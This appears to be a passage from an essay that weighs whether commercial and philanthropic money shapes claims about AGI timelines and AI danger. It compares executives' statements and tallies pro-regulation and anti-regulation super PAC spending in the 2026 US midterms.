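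Companies can also distract lawmakers without claiming that AGI is close. An executive who wants lawmakers to ignore biased hiring software can talk about a catastrophe that might happen "one day", and a distant catastrophe may even work better, since it gives nobody a reason to regulate this year. A company that wants to distract lawmakers therefore mostly has a reason to say that AGI is dangerous, whereas saying that it is close helps with sales.

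### Alexander's two replies

Scott Alexander, who helped to write AI 2027 and so isn't neutral, published a reply to these arguments in October 2026, calling them "clearly false". He argues that AI experts outside the companies are as worried as those inside. He cites an AI Impacts survey in which 72% of researchers thought society should give AI safety research higher priority. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people about AI and put the chance that it would destroy humanity at between 10% and 50%. Hinton shared the Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio, who turned to campaigning the same year, and Yann LeCun, who isn't worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

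This is strong evidence that people don't need a salary from an AI company to fear AI. It is much weaker evidence that they don't need one to expect AGI soon. The heads of AI companies have predicted human-level AI by 2026 to 2029, while the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave 2047 for machines that could do every task. People outside the companies share the fear but expect AGI later, which is roughly what we would see if commercial incentives affected the companies' predictions. We would also see this if company leaders simply knew more. Todd scored recent forecasts and found the leaders only slightly too optimistic about progress, which gives some support to that explanation.

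Second, Alexander argues that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. In October 2013, Amodei, who didn't work in technology at the time, had a discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, running to 62 pages in transcript, about how to stop superintelligence from destroying humanity. In a 2017 podcast, as an OpenAI employee, he worried about an arms race and hoped to get organisations to cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested that AI companies form a coalition and eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to the same questions: "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

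So Amodei didn't invent his fear to sell shares in Anthropic, and his recent proposals resemble what he wanted nine years earlier. But someone can sincerely believe something for years and later gain a reason to state it more strongly, or to stop looking for evidence against it. Amodei's worry in 2013 that superintelligence might kill everyone also doesn't show when he thought it would arrive.

Selection can also affect founders as it does grantees. If several sincere founders seek money at the same time, the one who expects AGI earliest offers investors the largest and quickest return and probably raises the most. Investment can therefore favor early AGI forecasts even if no founder's views change.

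The argument from early beliefs also applies to the other side. LeCun said publicly in 2019 that truly intelligent machines were a long way off, so he too held his view before he had his present company, although he worked for Facebook at the time.

### What executives have said

If warning that AI might cause human extinction helps sell it, the executives who sell the most AI should be giving that warning. The journalist Garrison Lovely checked this in 2024 by collecting technology executives' statements about extinction. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said that AI might cause it, but among the leaders of the largest technology companies, only Elon Musk had said so explicitly.

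| Executive | Statement |
|---|---|
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft (2023) | "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast" |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta (2016) | Fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid |
| Jeff Bezos, Amazon (2018) | The idea of an AI overlord is "overhyped" |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia (2023) | AI is "no different than how microwaves work" |

Huang is the hardest case for the sales-pitch theory to explain. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every company trying to build AGI, and its value rose about eightfold in two years, to $3.4 trillion, while he dismissed the danger. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg went further and invited Musk to a private meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, California's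 AI safety bill.

Lovely's comparison is good evidence against an industry-wide plot. It is weaker evidence against the claim that AI start-ups use warnings to raise money, because Microsoft and Amazon profit heavily from other products and don't need a story about AGI to attract capital. Microsoft had a reason to hope that AGI was far off, since its licence to OpenAI's technology at the time excluded AGI.

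Lovely also found that the warnings had softened as the AI companies grew. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By November 2023 he didn't think everyone was going to die, and his September 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, didn't mention extinction. The next month Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, about how well AI could turn out. Lovely thinks both men were responding to pressure from investors and regulators. One reader explained Altman's record less generously, saying he had used the fear of AI to found and fund OpenAI, then dropped it when safety became an obstacle to profit.

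In those cheerful essays, Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. When the two men had most reason to reassure customers and politicians, they talked less about the danger but kept the early dates. This is consistent with the idea that claims of imminent AGI are good for business and warnings of doom are not, but also with the simpler explanation that they believed the dates. In 2026 both returned to warning about the danger, when such warnings were prompting calls to regulate their companies.

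### Leading the Future

The industry's largest election effort began in August 2025 with Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates). It supports light regulation and one national set of AI rules that overrides state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page from the writer Molly White's tracker of technology money in politics, lists donations of $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million from Brockman and his wife Anna together, and $500,000 from the investor Ron Conway.

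Leading the Future said in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The committees' filings total only $80.8 million by Citation Needed's count, which probably includes $5 million twice because Leading the Future had passed that amount to its Democratic arm, Think Big. Some of the difference may have gone to an affiliate that doesn't disclose its donors, and some may have been promised but not given. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI, according to Curi's *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026).

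The undisclosed affiliate is Build American AI, the group named in one of the influencer advertisements that Dowdell found. It runs issue campaigns and organises supporters against stricter regulation. NOTUS reports that Leading the Future gave it $5 million in 2025, but its total income and spending aren't public.

Innovation Council Action announced in March 2026 that it had $100 million to promote President Trump's AI agenda. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, runs it, and MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda* reports that he doesn't plan to name its donors. Almost three months after the launch, Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no election spending in federal and state records and no advertising on Google or Meta. A video celebrating American AI companies had 15 views. The group told Transformer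 that earlier reports of its spending plans were still accurate. Until a payment turns up, the $100 million should be counted as announced rather than spent.

Meta has its own super PAC, which was expected to spend about $65 million, mostly on state races, according to Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push*. Spending totals for congressional races don't include that money.

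### Anthropic's gifts and the money for regulation

Public First started a few months after Leading the Future, to oppose it, and supports stronger regulation. Its best-known backer is also an AI company, Anthropic. According to WYSU (2026), Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the network's super PACs, and said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while governments wrote AI policy. A second gift brought Anthropic's total to $40 million, according to Transformer. That is less than Andreessen and Horowitz gave to Leading the Future but more than the Brockmans did.

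Anthropic stipulated that Public First Action couldn't use its money to influence elections. The restriction matters less than it seems, because the nonprofit can pay for policy work with Anthropic's money and spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* reports that a spokesman didn't say how much of the nonprofit's income could go towards elections when asked. In June the nonprofit said it had raised $80 million, a quarter of it from Anthropic at that point, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The other donors remain mostly unknown.

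Citation Needed's *Public First* also records almost $3.2 million in direct donations from six Anthropic staff, including $1 million from Amodei and $400,000 from Jan Leike, a safety researcher. Amodei and any employee with shares have a commercial interest in regulation if it burdens smaller rivals. But staff at AI companies don't always give in their employer's interest. Curi names an OpenAI researcher among the donors to candidates who favour regulation, while OpenAI's president was funding the opposition.

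Industry money and safety money are hard to separate. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies and a few leading figures gave more than $180 million to super PACs and undisclosed-donor groups before the midterms. The total includes money from Anthropic, so safety advocates who cite it as the opposition's spending are also counting money from some of their own allies.

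### Comparing like with like

The most comparable figures are for super PAC spending on candidates for Congress. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, which uses federal filings up to 11 November, puts Leading the Future's two party arms at $36.0 million and Public First's at $26.8 million. Citation Needed records another $2.5 million from Building the Future, a committee that Leading the Future's network formed late in the campaign to back candidates who favour data centres. Including this, the industry network spent about 1.4 times as much as its rival.

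Both sides spent much of their money on one race, the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. One of the candidates, Alex Bores, co-authored the state's AI safety law. Public First's network spent $15.0 million supporting him, and Leading the Future's industry network spent $8.2 million opposing him. Outside that race, Leading the Future's network spent about 2.6 times as much as Public First's.

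| Kind of spending | For lighter regulation | For stronger regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Super PACs, on candidates for Congress | $38.5 million | $26.8 million |
| The same, without the Bores race | $30.3 million | $11.8 million |
| Issue campaigns by nonprofits | Build American AI: at least $5 million received, total unknown | Public First Action: $80 million raised by June, by its own account |
| Company PACs' gifts to campaigns | Google $893,000; Amazon $859,000; Microsoft $587,000 | Anthropic $62,000 |

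The company PACs in the last row give for many reasons, and Google's gifts may have nothing to do with AI.

Curi reports a larger figure for the safety side, $48 million by October. This also counts individual donors and other groups, such as the Guardrails Alliance, a group that tech workers support and that had raised $11.7 million. A fair comparison with the industry would add investors' and executives' personal donations to candidates, and Meta's state spending, to Leading the Future's $38.5 million. Nobody seems to have added those up, so the $48 million figure doesn't show that safety advocates outspent the industry.

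Lobbying spending is harder to compare. A company's federal disclosures usually give one sum per quarter for all subjects, so Meta's spending on AI is mixed in with its spending on privacy and competition. Comparing that sum with the total for a safety group that lobbies only on AI would overstate the industry's advantage in AI lobbying.

ControlAI has sponsored videos and, if Dowdell is right, industry groups on the other side have paid influencers. Published spending figures don't show which side spent more.

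In congressional races, the two sides' funding was much closer than one would expect from comparing the $740 billion with a few charities' money, partly because one of the large companies was paying for the charities' side.

### What the election money bought

Bores lost his primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. By then AI groups had spent $27 million on the race, including smaller groups' support for Bores, according to Fortune (2026). Lasher told the companies behind the groups, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you". Leading the Future had defeated Bores, its target, but Lasher was also likely to favour safety rules in Congress.

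After that, both networks spent much less. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future then lost the biggest of those races. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million unspent. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

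The side that wanted regulation had mixed results too. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counts Manny Rutinel's win in Colorado as a success for that side, since Public First had spent $600,000 against his opponent. Public First also spent $960,000 helping Rhett Marques through a Republican primary in Alabama, but he lost in November.

These results are poor evidence of what voters think of AI. Democrats won control of Congress, and most Republicans whom either AI network had backed lost along with many others. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) puts the AI super PACs' total at $79 million for both camps, about 2% of the roughly $4 billion in outside spending that PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* covers. The votes on data centres are better evidence, because voters decided on them directly and rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures.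 That suggests the industry's money did little to make AI popular.

None of this spending was about when AGI will arrive. Leading the Future's main demand, a national law that overrides state ones, is compatible with AGI arriving in 2028 or in 2080. In Kansas, a conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future ran an advertisement that promoted AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it for their own benefit. The advertisement contained nothing about timelines. The commercial pressure on timelines comes from the need to raise capital, which favours predictions that AGI will arrive soon.

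### "They are paid too"

Defenders of the safety movement can therefore truthfully say that many of its accusers have money at stake. Johnston made this point about the online attacks of September 2026, and the election filings provide further evidence for it. Andreessen, who wrote that safety researchers "are paid to be doomers", has since put $25 million into electing candidates who would not regulate his investments.

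This is a good reason to give less weight to Andreessen's word, but it doesn't answer the charge. The earlier arithmetic for disinterested and salaried experts also applies to accusers. If you start with a 40% suspicion that grants have distorted what safety researchers say about AGI, an accusation from someone disinterested should raise it to about 73%, and one from someone with money at stake only to about 43%. Learning of the accuser's investments shouldn't take you below 40%, because those investments are not evidence about the grants.

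An accuser's motives matter even less when the accusation comes with documents. Anyone can check Weiss-Blatt's original total, whatever they think of her. Politico's list of Senate offices with fellows paid by Open Philanthropy would be just as accurate if an AI company had leaked it. Bias is a reason to discount the parts that readers have to take on trust, such as Sacks's claim that the money explains why Americans dislike AI.

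If a foundation paid for a study showing that AI companies exaggerate how close AGI is, the companies could fairly question the foundation's motives, but they would still have to answer the study. If people with one financial interest predict AGI in 2029 and people with the opposite interest predict 2060, a reader has no particular reason to believe the midpoint. Safety groups and AI companies may not even have opposite interests on timelines, since a group that raises money by stressing urgency and a company that raises money on the prospect of AGI both benefit when people expect AGI soon.
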